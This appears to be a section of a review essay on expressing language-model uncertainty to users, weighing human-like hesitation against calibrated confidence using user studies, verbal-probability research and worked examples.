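With ordinary explanations, people's estimates of how likely GPT-3.5's answers were to be right were off by about 26 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. For GPT-4o, people's calibration error was only slightly larger than the model's, but people were still poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

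Wording and length both strongly affected people's confidence. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

The benefit of matched wording is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.203 and its discrimination was 0.649. These results are still better than those for ordinary explanations, but the improvement is only a little over half as large as with the chosen cut-offs.

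These results support the claim that people judge models by human habits, since a longer explanation also tends to make a person more persuasive. But they don't show that a model needs human-like uncertainty. The matched wording conveyed the model's own token probabilities, and nobody had checked whether those probabilities varied with people's uncertainty.

### What people take confidence to mean

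Later studies found smaller effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Each participant saw only one answer and had no other to compare it with, which may have weakened the effect.

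In interviews, eight users interpreted confidence percentages in different ways. Some thought the percentage was the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Making the number more human-like would not remove this ambiguity, because someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will check too little regardless of how the number was calculated.

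*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also reports a modest effect. Participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference.

It also matters which part of an answer a warning covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not seem to help them detect errors. Showing it for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. A measure that matches human doubt can therefore still fail users because of how a designer presents it.

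### People can be sure and wrong

The most serious objection to human-like uncertainty is that people are often confident when they are wrong. Moore, Watson and colleagues accept this and conclude that calibration may be the wrong goal for a model meant to behave like a person. But if a model is meant to give reliable answers, people's misplaced confidence is a reason not to make its uncertainty resemble theirs.

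The harm from human-like uncertainty depends on whether the model makes mistakes where people expect them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that look easy to people and gets 30 wrong, then answers 100 that look hard and gets 5 wrong. A user has time to check only the half with the lower confidence. If the model's confidence resembles a person's, the user checks the answers to the hard-looking questions, which contain only 5 of the 35 errors.

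| | Confidence on easy-looking questions | Confidence on hard-looking questions | Errors among the checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like measure | 95% | 70% | 5 of 35 |
| Calibrated measure | 70% | 95% | 30 of 35 |

A user who follows the human-like measure looks at the wrong half. Human-like uncertainty also does not give a model human-like errors, which weakens the argument from expectations. The user would see hesitation where they expected it, but also confident mistakes on questions that looked easy. Warren and colleagues found that when people learned a chatbot's answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the chatbot had shown high confidence.

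Supporters can reply that the conflict is often small. If people and a model find the same questions hard, one ranking of the questions by uncertainty can serve both purposes. A developer can then correct general overconfidence by rescaling the numbers without changing their order, though this can't help in the example above, where the order is wrong. Moore, Roberts and Watson found several entropy measures that were related to both human disagreement and correctness, but the number of answer options may have inflated the relation with disagreement.

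### Different blind spots

Moore, Roberts and colleagues also give an argument against resemblance. A person and a model with different weaknesses can each correctly answer questions that the other gets wrong. Suppose a person is right on 70% of questions and a model on 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2), so someone who always knew which of them to trust would be right 94% of the time. If the person also misses every question that the model misses, the best possible result is 80%.

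The calculation concerns errors, but uncertainty determines whether people can take advantage of the difference. A warning is most useful on a question that the user wrongly thinks is easy, but a measure that closely follows human doubt produces warnings mainly on questions the user was already unsure about.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing an AI's confidence did not improve people's decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar limit in their multiple-choice experiments. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39%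 of the time.

This limits the argument from blind spots, since a warning about an unfamiliar weakness helps a user correct an answer only if the user knows the subject or can look it up. Most of the participants were not experts, and in the trivia experiment the researchers told them not to look anything up. A doctor who reads a doubtful answer about a drug is better able to check it. A user who can't correct an answer may still benefit from knowing not to act on it.

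### Translating numbers into words

If the problem is that people misread "mostly certain", a developer can keep a calibrated number and choose better words for it, without having to make the model hesitate as people do. The matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment was a simple translation of numbers into words.

Models and people largely agree on what words for probability mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions of probability, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average for "possible" is misleading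 because some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so a developer would do better to avoid the word than to copy the average.

Models don't reliably choose suitable words for their uncertainty by themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of thousands of hedging phrases and trained a small program to convert a phrase into a confidence score. Its scores typically differed from the human averages by about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. When they used the program to test models on a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5 mini's wording had a calibration error of 0.48. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the error to 0.34, which is still large.

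People also vary more than these averages suggest. Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings they collected, and discarded those far from the average for each level of confidence. Their program therefore learned how a typical reader understands a phrase such as "probably", which an individual reader may understand quite differently.

Supporters of human-like uncertainty have a better reply: translation changes how a model expresses doubt but not which questions it doubts. Even a perfectly worded warning can surprise a user who thought the question was easy. Whether that is a fault depends on the user's purpose. Someone who wants a correct answer benefits from the warning, but a psychologist using the model in place of a human participant gets the wrong data.

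None of these user studies compared a human-like measure with a calibrated one. Researchers could give two groups the same answers and wording scale, but base the warnings on human disagreement for one group and on the model's accuracy for the other. They could then count how many errors each group accepted.

### Conditions for a human-consistent measure

Roberts and colleagues called for a "human-consistent measure" but did not define one. The experiments since then suggest four conditions.

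Like a person's, a model's uncertainty should rise with fan for both listed facts and new combinations, and should be higher for unusual members of a category when the task is to name the category. In GPT-4.1, uncertainty measured by token probability moves in the opposite direction with fan for listed facts. Researchers could correct a measure that was always reversed by changing its sign, but they can't do this for the coefficient of variation across dropout copies, because its direction differed between masked models and the GPT-2 family.

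A measure of human-like uncertainty should work across model families and sizes. If it works in only one family, it may depend on how that family's developer trained the models. It should also work on instruct models, because most people use those and instruction tuning tends to weaken the match with human disagreement.

**A measure's correlation with human uncertainty should hold after controlling for mean probability and number of options.** If the standard deviation across 50 copies only repeats what the mean probability already shows, the extra runs add nothing. Entropy can't pass this test on yes-or-no questions, because the probability of "yes" completely determines it. The control for number of options applies to any measure tested on questions with different numbers of options.

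A measure of human-like uncertainty should work on open answers, because people seldom give a chatbot a list of options. Moore, Roberts and colleagues used response times as their human measure, but a fair test needs a better one, such as ratings of how sure people were.

Few purposes need all four.

| Purpose | Fan and typicality | Families and sizes | Controls | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
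| Telling users how likely an answer is to be right | No; calibration matters instead | Yes, for models in use | Only to justify the cost of measuring spread | Yes |
| Hesitating where users expect it | Yes | Yes, for models in use | Yes | Yes |
| Standing in for people in an experiment or survey | Yes, in memory experiments | No; one suitable model is enough | Yes | Only if the study uses them |
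| Studying whether text alone can teach human-like hesitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
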